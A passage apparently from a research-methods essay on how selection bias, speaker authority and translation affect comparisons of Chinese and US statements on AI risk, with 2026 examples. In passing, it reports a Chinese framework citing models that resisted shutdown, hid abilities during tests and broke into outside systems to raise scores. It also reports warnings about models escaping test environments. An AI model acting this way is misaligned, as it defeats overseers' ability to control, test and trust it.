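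Local sites failed more often than national ones. Anhui province blocks foreign visitors on at least 51 of its sub-domains, and Henan on 41. A foreign researcher is therefore more likely to read a national initiative about keeping AI under control than a city's plan for attracting AI companies. Since local policies on AGI mainly promote development, the blocking probably makes Chinese official writing look more concerned with safety than it is. The size of the effect is unknown because Brussee counted websites, not documents. The problem may be growing. *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026), a news analysis, reported in June that several government sites had recently become unreachable from many places abroad.

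Researchers in China face a similar obstacle when they study the United States. Brussee notes that various US government and military sites block visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong. He also cites an estimate that 13.7 per cent of American media outlets block readers in some places, a practice that spread after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Teams in Beijing, Berlin and Washington could therefore use the same search terms and collect different sets of American statements.

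### What gets translated

Most foreign readers depend on what someone else chooses to translate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, publishes the criteria for its translation project, Interpret: China. CSIS considers the reputation and affiliations of the author and publisher, how widely others cite the document, and whether it offers insight into the range of debate. It also considers whether the text gives the official line or a new argument that might influence policy, and whether the author means to signal a position to audiences at home or abroad.

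These criteria are sensible for a reader who wants to understand a debate and has time for twenty documents, but they would be poor criteria for drawing a representative sample. Suppose that 95 out of 100 Chinese policy articles on AI discuss its industrial uses and five discuss loss of control. An editor who wants to show the range of debate might reasonably translate three of the 95 and two of the five. A reader who treated the translations as a representative sample would conclude that 40 per cent of the articles discuss loss of control, when the true figure is five per cent.

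Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) chose many English sources for *China x AI Reference list* because they expected most of their readers not to know Chinese well, and they warn against forming strong views from the selection. Wasil and Durgin relied less on other people's choices about what to translate, since Durgin translated relevant Chinese statements when no English version existed. Machine translation now lets almost anyone do the same cheaply, but it helps only with texts the researcher has already found.

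### What the search finds and the analyst keeps

Keyword searches favour people who share the researcher's vocabulary, so they can miss relevant texts that use other words. For example, Wasil and Durgin quote a 2020 warning by Bingxing Fang, a network security specialist, that "AI actants" might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". The quoted passage uses none of the three keywords that Wasil and Durgin list, so a search for those words would find the text only if they appeared elsewhere in it.

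A researcher can measure what a keyword search misses by reading a random sample of all speeches in full and checking how many of those that express worry about AI the keywords would have found. Doing this in both languages would show whether the search finds a larger share of such speeches in one country than in the other.

The analyst then decides which search results belong in the corpus. Wasil and Durgin favored influential speakers, but their rule of keeping only statements that acknowledged the risks affects the numbers much more.

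### Calculating the effect

Let s1 be the chance that a concerned expert enters the corpus, and s0 the chance that an unconcerned expert does. If a share p of N experts are concerned, the corpus will contain about N × p × s1 concerned experts and N × (1 − p) × s0 unconcerned ones. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

observed odds of concern = true odds × (s1/s0).

Odds here are the number of concerned experts for each unconcerned one. If 30 per cent of experts are concerned, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43.

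Two hypothetical countries each have a thousand experts, of whom 300 are concerned. In country A, a concerned expert has a 30 per cent chance of entering the corpus and an unconcerned expert a 10 per cent chance, so s1/s0 is 3. The study finds 90 concerned experts and 70 unconcerned ones, and reports that 56 per cent are concerned. In country B, every expert has a 20 per cent chance, so s1/s0 is 1. The study finds 60 concerned experts and 140 unconcerned ones, and correctly reports 30 per cent. Concern is equally common among experts in both countries, but the study makes it look almost twice as common in A.

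Small advantages at each stage can produce a ratio of 3. An opinion has to pass every filter, so the overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each one. If six filters each favour concerned experts by 20 per cent, the overall ratio is 1.2^6, or about 2.99, though none of the six would look badly biased on its own. Filters that favour opposite sides partly cancel out, as they might where worried experts seldom speak but translators seek out those who do.

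Collecting more statements doesn't correct this bias. If the chances of finding a concerned expert and an unconcerned one both double in country A, the study finds 180 concerned experts and 140 unconcerned ones. The concerned share is still 56 per cent, and the larger corpus makes that wrong figure look more reliable.

Selection biases a comparison to the extent that the ratio s1/s0 differs between the two countries. In the example, the observed odds are 1.29 in A and 0.43 in B, three times as high in A, so A really is more worried than B unless A's s1/s0 is at least three times B's. A researcher can calculate this break-even figure for any pair of countries and judge whether the filters could plausibly differ that much. Fairly ordinary differences in access and translation could account for all of a 1.5-fold difference in observed odds, but a twentyfold difference would be much harder to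 attribute to selection.

### Selecting on the outcome

When an analyst discards every unconcerned statement, s0 is zero and the ratio is infinite. The corpus then shows 100 per cent concern whether the true share is 5 per cent or 95 per cent. Such a study can show that concerned statements exist, but not how common they are.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explained why selecting cases by their outcome spoils attempts to explain that outcome. Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

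A collection of warnings about AI from Chinese scientists can't show whether studying in the West makes them more likely to worry, because it leaves out scientists who aren't worried. Even if nearly every scientist in the collection has studied in the West, unworried scientists may have done so just as often.

Geddes's rule has exceptions. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* points out that a researcher testing a necessary condition often should select on the outcome. If somebody claims that Chinese scientists worry about extinction only after working with Western safety researchers, the worried scientists are the right people to examine, because finding even one who had never had such contact would refute the claim.

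The effect of selection bias also depends on the comparison a researcher wants to make. According to *Insights and Pitfalls*, debates about selection bias in qualitative research sometimes stall over misunderstandings about the outcome and the right comparison. A set of warnings is a badly biased sample of expert opinion, but it might reasonably represent the views of experts who are worried. It could then show whether they fear misuse more than loss of control, provided that the earlier filters did not favour either fear.

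### Worst-case bounds

Even when nobody knows s1 and s0, a researcher with a complete list of experts can put limits, often called Manski bounds, on the true share. Horowitz and Manski (1995) set out the reasoning for surveys in which some people don't answer. Except in special cases, the missing answers make an exact estimate impossible without assumptions that the data can't test, but the researcher can still calculate the lowest and highest values that the missing answers allow.

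A hypothetical list contains 200 experts, of whom 60 have spoken publicly about extreme AI risk. Of those 60, 45 voiced concern and 15 did not. If none of the 140 silent experts is concerned, the share of concerned experts on the list is 45 out of 200, or 22.5 per cent. If all 140 are concerned, the share is 185 out of 200, or 92.5 per cent. The interval is 70 percentage points wide, equal to the share of experts who have not spoken. The lecture notes *Partial Identification* derive the same rule from an example about house sales.

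A press release would probably say that 75 per cent of experts who have spoken are concerned, which is true but describes all 200 only if the silent experts resemble the speakers. The wider interval is also valid only if the 60 who spoke meant what they said. If up to six of them might hold the opposite view, the interval widens to between 19.5 and 95.5 per cent.

Bounds this wide can still settle some comparisons. Suppose that in a second country 180 out of 200 experts have spoken and 20 of them voice concern. The true share there lies between 10 and 20 per cent. Since the first country's share is at least 22.5 per cent, a larger share of its experts is concerned, whatever the silent experts in either country think. If the second country's range had been 15 to 50 per cent, the two ranges would have overlapped and the data alone could not have ranked the countries.

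A researcher can narrow the bounds by adding an explicit assumption. If silent experts are no more likely to be concerned than those who have spoken, the upper limit in the first country falls from 92.5 to 75 per cent. This assumption is plausible where concern gives people a reason to speak, but not where worried experts are afraid to. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) used household data from ten European countries to calculate bounds on each country's poverty rate, with and without extra assumptions, to see how far missing answers and measurement errors could affect the comparison.

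### Remedies and their costs

The most valuable change is to list the speakers first and then search for each one. The list should come from a source unrelated to views on AI risk, such as the senior authors at major AI conferences. This gives the study the known denominator it needs to calculate bounds. The search is slow, though. At two hours a name, 200 experts in each of two countries take 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks. Chinese names add to the work because many people share the same spelling in Latin letters, and the researcher has to tell them apart by employer and field. Taking a random sample from a longer list reduces the work but makes the result less precise. Any list will also leave some people out, and one based on conferences would miss most officials.

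Experts for whom the search finds no statement need their own category. Counting them as unconcerned pushes the estimated share of concerned experts to its lower bound, and dropping them assumes that they hold the same views as those who spoke. It also helps to separate people who often discuss AI without mentioning extreme risk from people who never discuss AI in public, and to record when a website failed to load. Even then, silence is hard to interpret, because a person may be indifferent, cautious or not invited to speak. Reports seldom include a "no statement found" category, perhaps because a large one makes them less quotable.

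Researchers should put as much effort into finding people who dismiss the risk as into finding people who fear it. For a list of named experts, that means spending the same time on each person and using search terms for both views. In Chinese, the terms for dismissal might include *qiren youtian* (杞人忧天), an idiom for needless worry. This can nearly double the search time, and it is still less reliable for finding sceptics than worriers, because a sceptic may dismiss the risk in half a sentence of a talk about something else.

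Publishing exclusions takes less work. The researcher keeps a log of every text the search found, with the reason for dropping it and a dated copy in case the original changes. Copyright may prevent the release of full copies, but a list of titles and reasons usually avoids that problem. The risk to the people and sources involved is more serious. A Chinese scholar may not want to be listed in a foreign database of opinions on a sensitive subject. And if the Journal's account of 2023 is right, detailed foreign research using open Chinese sources has already contributed to their closure once. Publishing exactly which sites and databases proved useful could encourage officials to restrict those too.

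A colleague in China could repeat the search and compare the results, which would solve part of the access problem but can put the colleague at risk. When CNKI closed some of its databases, Vilma Seeberg of Kent State University told Times Higher Education that wider restrictions would force foreign scholars back to asking contacts in China "to take risks" to send them data. Searching from Hong Kong is safer for people on the mainland and, on Brussee's figures, would give access to about two thirds of government sites instead of fewer than half.

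Finally, a study can show how its result changes with s1/s0. The table below does this for the 200 experts in the earlier example. The first and last rows are the worst-case bounds.

| Assumed s1/s0 | True share concerned | Concerned experts who spoke | Unconcerned experts who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 92.5% | 45 of 185 | 15 of 15 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 45 of 171 | 15 of 29 |
| 1 | 75% | 45 of 150 | 15 of 50 |
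| 3 | 50% | 45 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| 5 | 37.5% | 45 of 75 | 15 of 125 |
| 10.3 | 22.5% | 45 of 45 | 15 of 155 |

The last two columns help a reader judge which rows are realistic. In the bottom row, every concerned expert has spoken, which is hard to believe of any profession. The row for a ratio of 3 requires that 45 per cent of concerned experts and 15 per cent of unconcerned experts have spoken, which seems quite possible. The table takes a few minutes to make, but an author who meant to write that three quarters of experts are worried may then have to write that the share could plausibly be half.

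A team that lacks the resources to list and search hundreds of experts can still log its exclusions and publish a table like this one. If the team kept only expressions of concern, it can't produce the table, because s0 is zero and dividing by it gives no value to vary.

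## Deciding who speaks for a country

Even a complete and unbiased set of statements includes some by presidents and some by professors. To infer a national position from the set, a researcher has to decide which speakers have the standing to state one.

### Ranking Chinese sources

Specialists in Chinese foreign policy have worked on this problem longest, because for decades official texts were almost all they had. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), Paul Godwin and Alice Miller studied how Beijing had signalled its intentions before using force, as in Korea in 1950 and Vietnam in 1979. They described a hierarchy of official texts in which a formal statement in the government's name outranks one from the foreign ministry, which outranks a spokesman's answer at a routine briefing. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has a similar hierarchy, in which an editorial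 outranks an article signed "Commentator". Analysts take a warning more seriously when it moves up either hierarchy, even if the wording has barely changed.

Michael Swaine, who wrote a series on Chinese views for *China Leadership Monitor*, sorted Chinese texts into three classes. Authoritative texts include leaders' remarks, ministry statements, and *People's Daily* editorials and Commentator articles. Quasi-authoritative texts are mainly *People's Daily* commentaries under collective pen names such as Zhong Sheng, which suggest a senior view without committing the leadership to it. Everything else is non-authoritative, including statements by scholars and retired officers and most newspaper articles. Swaine still read these texts to see how widely opinions ranged, but he did not attribute their views to the state.

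Both schemes suit diplomatic crises, in which officials choose words as signals. AI policy also includes technical standards and company documents, which neither scheme covers. A text that companies must obey may come from officials far below the leaders who make speeches. A researcher therefore has to ask on whose behalf the speaker can make commitments and whether anyone has to comply with the text. The table adapts the method to Chinese texts on AI, roughly in order of rank.

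| Text | Whose position it states | Does anyone have to comply? | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Party and state | Officials treat it as guidance | How much of the speech concerns risk |
| Party decision | Party leadership | Officials do | Whether the risk gets more than a clause |
| Law or regulation | The state | Yes | Whether it covers extreme risks at all |
| Standard or framework | The issuing committee and its ministry | Only if it is mandatory | Draft or final |
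| Ministry spokesman | The ministry, and on foreign affairs the state | No | The question that prompted the answer |
| State newspaper | The Party, for a *People's Daily* editorial; otherwise the paper | No | Which paper, and in which language |
| State think tank | The think tank | No | Whether officials commissioned the work |
| Professor | The professor | No | Any government advisory role |
| Firm | The firm | Only the firm, if it made a promise | Whether an executive or an employee is speaking |

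Lower-ranking speakers in China usually treat the leader's text as settled. Xi Jinping gave a major speech on AI in July 2026, and state television soon interviewed Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute of a state research academy. According to Fudan University, Wei said the speech "comprehensively elaborated China's position". If ten agencies repeat a sentence from such a speech, they are all acknowledging the same position, so the researcher has found only one.

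### Drafts, final texts and binding force

Chinese technical documents usually show their status on the cover. In January 2026 the standards committee TC260, which works under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued a practice guide on the safe use of AI applications, marked 征求意见稿 ("draft for comment") under the title. National standards have code letters that show their force: GB for mandatory, GB/T for recommended and GB/Z for guidance. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, cites GB/Z 185-2026, a Chinese guidance standard on the identity of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

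Drafts matter because drafters can delete passages, as they did with the mention of chemical and biological weapons in the generative AI standard that Siddiqui and colleagues studied. They may have decided that the danger was remote, that companies could not test for it, or that it belonged in another document. The deletion alone doesn't show which reason applied, or that officials had stopped worrying about these weapons. In fact, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warned in September 2025 that extremists might use AI to obtain knowledge of such weapons (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Researchers should save every version with its date and status, and record each deletion as a finding.

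Databases and news reports often leave a document's status unclear. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, lists TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) as "enacted", a word most readers associate with laws, although the framework is guidance. Two versions of one Reuters report describe a policy on AI agents that three Chinese agencies issued in May 2026. NDTV's version calls it "guidelines", while CNA's, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, calls it "rules", and both say it requires developers to act.

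Non-binding texts can still indicate future regulation. Sheehan and Singer found that within four months of its first framework, TC260 had a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. A passage in a framework is therefore better evidence of future regulation than the same passage in a professor's article, but weaker than a binding rule. CNA notes that in 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI.

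### Domestic and foreign audiences

A government may publish a document to influence foreign opinion or to instruct its own officials. Sheehan and Singer show how to tell which purpose Framework 2.0 served. Its official English translation and references to international cooperation suggested a foreign audience. But the CAC released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. The first version had also led to Chinese standards. They concluded that the framework was mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, which made it more likely to reflect real thinking about the risks.

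That inference is reasonable for a technical document that companies and regulators will use. It is weaker for domestic propaganda, which can be as insincere as anything written for foreigners.

### Countries without a single hierarchy

The Chinese ranking works because officials rarely contradict the leader in public, whereas American officials often do. A president can state the executive branch's policy, but only Congress can pass federal laws, and its individual members speak for themselves. A president's policy can also lose its authority, as President Biden's executive order on AI did when his successor rescinded it. OhmyNews adds that the National Security Council and several departments share responsibility for AI security, while states such as California and companies' own safety policies fill gaps in federal law.

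Agreement among officials is therefore less informative in China than in the United States. When a Chinese ministry repeats Xi's words, a researcher learns little about what the ministry would have said otherwise. A researcher would learn much more if a US president and his opponents in Congress endorsed the same limit on AI, because neither has to follow the other.

In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, but member governments and the European Parliament have to agree on them. During negotiations over the AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and favouring codes of conduct instead. Parliament wanted binding rules, and the final Act includes some. A researcher collecting European statements that month would have found no single EU position, however they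 ranked the speakers. The adopted Act settled the law, but a government that opposed part of it may keep arguing for change.

### China from July to September 2026

Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi told delegates to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, official English version). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. She cautioned that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and that it was unclear whether the leadership feared the same failures as foreign safety researchers.

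In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only briefly. In Xi's remarks, safety was the second of four main points, after a first point on innovation and open source. The passage on human control ends with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that Chinese officials often make about American technology restrictions.

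In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Several Chinese texts appeared between 13 and 15 September, before a meeting between Xi and Trump planned for the 24th.

On the 13th, the CAC's magazine posted an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists the six risks he described. The first is to political security, since hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict. The rest, in order, are cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopolies, strain on laws and social governance, and changes in warfare. Loss of control is not one of the six headings. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen named two American models as signs of the new cyber threat but did not claim that anyone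 had used them against China.

A *Global Times* editorial the same day called the American proposals a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA. On the 14th *China Daily* called them a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Asked about the subject at a routine briefing that day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

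Also on the 14th, TC260 released its next framework at the opening of cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own improvement, and urges vigilance because it could advance beyond what humans can predict and control. A box in the text cites industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests or broke into outside systems to improve their scores. But the framework also calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务).

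Guo spoke about AI again on the 15th, this time urging governments to strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported.

#### Two pictures from the press

Reuters reported that Chinese authorities considered AI escaping human oversight "serious enough to plan for". Its evidence was mainly official: the 2024 and 2025 frameworks, the May policy on agents and Xi's speech. NDTV and CNA carried different versions of the story. Only NDTV's includes Xi's speech, and only CNA's, which is longer, includes the editorials and the "fearmongering" remark. Neither mentions Framework 3.0, perhaps because Xinhua did not post the announcement until the evening of the 14th. A researcher who relied on one version would miss at least two of the relevant texts.

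Two weeks later, a *New York Times* story gave a different impression. The Straits Times reprinted it as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which opens with the suggestion that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. A Russian-language summary by Minval Politika describes interviews with people close to the industry. One interviewee asked how anybody could persuade the Party, with its power over people's lives, that something living in a computer was a threat. Jie Cai, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said the industry was still focused on capabilities and innovation. Others regarded American warnings as the "marketing of fear". The story also described Chinese concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons, though in less apocalyptic terms.

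The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because Reuters was describing government documents, while the *Times* gave more room to attitudes in industry and research. A government can plan for loss of control over AI while engineers hardly discuss it. Headlines that refer only to "China" obscure this distinction. Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026), for example, summarises the *Times* story under a headline describing China as sceptical of warnings about catastrophic AI risk.

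Both news organisations also quoted people from Concordia AI. In CNA's version of the Reuters report, Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, said Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but framed and prioritised them differently. In the *Times* story, his colleague Liang Fang attributed China's attitude to a cultural tradition of seeing technology as a companion to humanity. The quotations are compatible, but Tse's supports a story about agreement and Liang's a story about difference.

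Chan (2026), in the *Times* opinion piece *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese companies see runaway self-improvement as a distant prospect because they lack computing power, and that policymakers seem to agree. TC260's preface is evidence against the claim about policymakers. However, Chan is right that Chinese political leaders do not publicly warn of human extinction in the way some American company leaders have.

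#### Which claims survive

| Text | Authority | Main audience | Occasion | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech | Highest | Foreign delegations and Chinese officials | International conference and launch of a new AI organisation | The leadership publicly supports measures against loss of control |
| Framework 3.0 | Official committee; final but not mandatory | Chinese regulators and companies, with a translation for foreigners | Annual domestic cybersecurity event | Official standards experts take self-improving AI seriously |
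| Chen's essay | A minister, writing about his ministry's field | Chinese officials, possibly also US negotiators | Regulator's magazine, eleven days before the planned summit | The security minister puts political security first |
| Guo's two remarks | Foreign ministry | Foreign governments and the press | Questions about American warnings | The ministry objects to alarmism but supports safeguards |
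| The two editorials | Non-authoritative | Mostly foreign readers of the English editions | American calls to slow down | State media may openly question American motives |

The best-supported claim is that China's leadership has publicly committed to keeping AI under human control, because Xi said so and no statement of equal rank contradicts him. The later texts add less support than the same number of independent statements would. Framework 3.0 repeats his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, and Guo borrowed his phrase "inherent and secondary risks".

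The warning about self-improvement does not appear in Xi's speech. It comes from a committee under the CAC, whose framework involved 26 research institutes, universities and companies, according to OhmyNews. On 1 September, a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, had also called for vigilance about advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems, CNA reports. This makes concern within the regulator quite credible, but it doesn't show that Xi shares the committee's view of self-improvement. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng says that the framework "is not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. China Daily prints a disclaimer that his views are not necessarily its own.

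The Chinese statements contradict the claim that China dismissed AI risk as fearmongering. Guo never said the danger was imaginary, and he called for safeguards against it the next day. Even the *Global Times* editorial argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". It objected to American motives and to a plan that seemed to leave China out.

The claim that Chinese officials do not regard AI as an existential threat is also too broad, because it fits the political leaders' words but not the standards committee's. Xi's speech does not mention extinction, and neither does Chen's essay, as The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) observes. But TC260's principles call for prompt action against risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) and for research into common guidelines on catastrophic AI risks.

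Some reports drew broader conclusions from Chen's essay than it supports. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* calls it Beijing's highest-level and most detailed account of AI security risks. It may be the most detailed, but Xi outranks Chen and had spoken on the subject two months earlier. Chen's ministry exists partly to protect Party rule, so he could be expected to put political security first. The leadership may share his ranking of political security above loss of control, since much of China's AI regulation concerns political content, but his essay alone can't establish that.

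Analysts disagree about why the essay appeared when it did. The law professor Henry Gao reads it as setting a red line before the talks with Washington, according to World Journal's *紐時：中國情報首長示警AI威脅中共執政 川習會前設談判紅線*. In the same article, Chan sees it as broadening earlier official warnings, which had dealt with particular tools or vulnerabilities. The timing fits Gao's reading, but the essay could also have been timed for cybersecurity week, which began the next day.

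None of these texts shows whether China would accept a joint slowdown. The editorials are hostile but not authoritative, Guo did not address the proposal's terms, and the "first priority" language in Framework 3.0 is general. MIRI's memo leaves out Chen's essay and the "fearmongering" remark, so its readers could easily overestimate the chances that China would accept.

A personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranks last. It is also from 13 September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that Liu wrote about living alongside superhuman AI and said that competition left him no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". He does not speak for DeepSeek, let alone China, but his post shows that some people in the Chinese industry think seriously about superhuman AI, which readers of the *Times* interviews might not expect.

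### The United States in the same weeks

The American statements that prompted the Chinese editorials came from people with no authority over national policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the world should slow AI development until it understood the risks better, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. Altman also said that progress "should be slower", according to ETV Bharat. ETV Bharat also reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, an estimate which Anthropic and the US government do not necessarily share.

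Trump was the only one of these speakers who could state the administration's position. The White House's September announcement about the term "super intelligence" does not amount to support for Amodei's proposal, and neither does Trump's November speech in Shenzhen, which rejected "globalist" regulation.

| Speaker | Authority | Audience and occasion | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | The executive branch, though he cannot legislate alone | Foreign leaders, at and after summits | The administration will discuss AI risk but opposes international regulation |
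| Amodei | Anthropic | The public, governments and rival companies, before a US-China summit | Anthropic's chief executive favours a collective slowdown |
| Altman | OpenAI | The same debate | The head of a rival company also favours a slower pace |

The *Global Times* departed from this ranking when it treated Anthropic's call as a plan to preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony". American readers make a similar mistake if they take a *Global Times* editorial for Chinese policy. But company leaders have authority over their own firms, so Amodei's words are better evidence than Trump's of whether Anthropic would delay a model.

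CNA's summary of the two countries also compares speakers of different rank. It contrasts an American debate about threats to humanity, led largely by company executives and researchers, with the views of "Chinese policymakers", who see AI as governable, so part of the contrast is between companies and governments. Comparing Xi with Trump would give a different result, since Xi called for measures against loss of control and Trump played down the dangers. The closest American match for Framework 3.0 is probably the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Sheehan and Singer compare with the previous version of the Chinese framework.

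## Translating and coding the statements

Researchers have to work out what a statement means as well as who made it and with what authority. A common difficulty in Chinese texts on AI is that one word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security".

### One word for safety and security

Sheehan writes "safety" or "security" where the context settles the meaning and "safety/security" where it doesn't. For years, senior Party leaders have called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan concludes that they mostly meant national security and China's own control over the technology, though an English reader might take "controllable" to mean that people will be able to stop a runaway system. Similarly, China's early rules on algorithms required "safety/security evaluations" that checked for politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' rights.

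In a 2025 article for the China Media Project, Alex Colville argued against reading Chinese "AI safety" in the Western sense. He examined standards that China's internet regulator released that March. They require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions, update the questions at least monthly, and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list, including "undermining national unity and social stability". One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A model can therefore pass a Chinese safety test by refusing to discuss subjects that an American safety researcher would consider harmless.

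Colville used the standards to challenge a more hopeful reading of an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had seen in it a "surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards. Colville points out that ten of the signatories contributed to the standards, and infers that they understood "safety" in the pledge in the same political sense. The warning is reasonable, but companies can use a word differently in two documents, especially when one is a legal requirement and the other a voluntary promise. Although the standards show what firms must test for, a researcher has to look at the dangers and tests described in the pledge itself to find out what it means.

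Other evidence supports Colville's reading of the standards. *AI Safety in China* #21 reports that the final versions of the country's first national standards on AI security addressed current harms, not emerging frontier risks. But Chinese evaluators sometimes combine political and technical concerns. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes, describes a test platform called FlagEval. It checks whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and whether it produces material that someone could use in a cyberattack. Coding the whole platform as either censorship or safety would leave out part of what it tests.

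The survey identifies another ambiguous term, 通用人工智能. Its most literal translation is "general-purpose AI", which already exists, but many translators write "artificial general intelligence", which suggests something far more powerful. The second translation can make a city's plan to support ordinary chatbots read like a plan to build superhuman machines. The choice of translation also affects the results of Wasil and Durgin's search, which began with this phrase.

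#### Official translations

Even an official English version can hide ambiguity in the original. The English text of TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework uses "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle, which puts "equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese text uses *anquan* in both places. Someone searching the English text for "safety" would therefore miss the principle, which a search for *anquan* in the Chinese text would find.

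Translators can also change how strong a commitment sounds. In the official English version of the Party's July 2024 plenum decision, the leadership promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". A researcher recording support for regulation would probably count the second version but perhaps not the first.

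US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called official translations of Chinese statements "never right" and urged colleagues to read the Chinese, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Never right'* (2025). The scholarly evidence is less sweeping. *What is Lost in Translation?* (Mokry, 2022) compares Chinese foreign policy statements with their official English translations. Its replication data, which cover selected statements from 2013 to 2019, divide the discrepancies into minor differences, differences in degree and differences in substance. These categories are also useful for AI texts, since a softened verb matters less than a missing sentence.

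*Translators and traitors* (Bell, 2022) explains why some discrepancies between Chinese and English versions of a statement are informative. The Chinese foreign ministry writes its Chinese statements more for readers at home and its English ones more for foreigners, so the English may better reflect what diplomats told other governments. A researcher studying what Beijing tells its own officials should use the Chinese, and one studying its diplomacy should read both.

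Unofficial translations often arrive late. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* lists guidelines for AI standards that China published in July 2024 and CSET translated in October 2025. A study that dated documents by their English versions would place the guidelines 15 months too late.

Researchers should store each passage in its original language beside the translation, with the translator's name and a note on every ambiguous term. For the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, the translator might note whether the passage concerns harm from AI systems, cybersecurity, political content or public emergencies, or whether the context leaves this unclear. A second translator should then interpret the same terms without seeing the first translator's notes.

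### Counting the neighbours of "safety"

Researchers can also use a computer to look for a word's meaning in the words around it. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) did this to find out whether the European Union, the United States and China mean the same thing by "safety". They used official AI policy texts, mainly from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

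They first divided the texts into tokens, which are words or fixed phrases such as "high risk". A program then slid a window of 15 tokens along each text and recorded which terms appeared together. To measure how closely two terms x and y are associated, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y).

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the terms appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, below 0 if they appear together less often than that, and 1 if they only ever appear together.

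| Texts | Closest neighbours of "safety" or *anquan* | NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Health, security | 0.517, 0.319 |
| United States | Robustness, reliability | 0.383, 0.342 |
| China | Stability, evaluation | 0.242, 0.226 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make more reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep socially stable. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the governments use the same words for fundamentally different objects. In their view, technical adjustments alone therefore cannot achieve coordination.

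The American result depends on very little text. As the window moves forward one token at a time, a word that occurs once normally appears in 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 American windows, and so does "reliability", which implies that each occurred once in the whole American corpus. "Robustness" shares 14 of its windows with "safety", which appears in 280. The published score implies a total of about 2,010 windows, so the calculation is

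log₂[(14/2,010) / ((280/2,010) × (15/2,010))] / −log₂(14/2,010) ≈ 2.74 / 7.17 ≈ 0.38.

If the drafter had put that one use of "robustness" in a different section, the leading American result would have disappeared. The counts also suggest that the corpus did not include the American AI Risk Management Framework, which defines both words.

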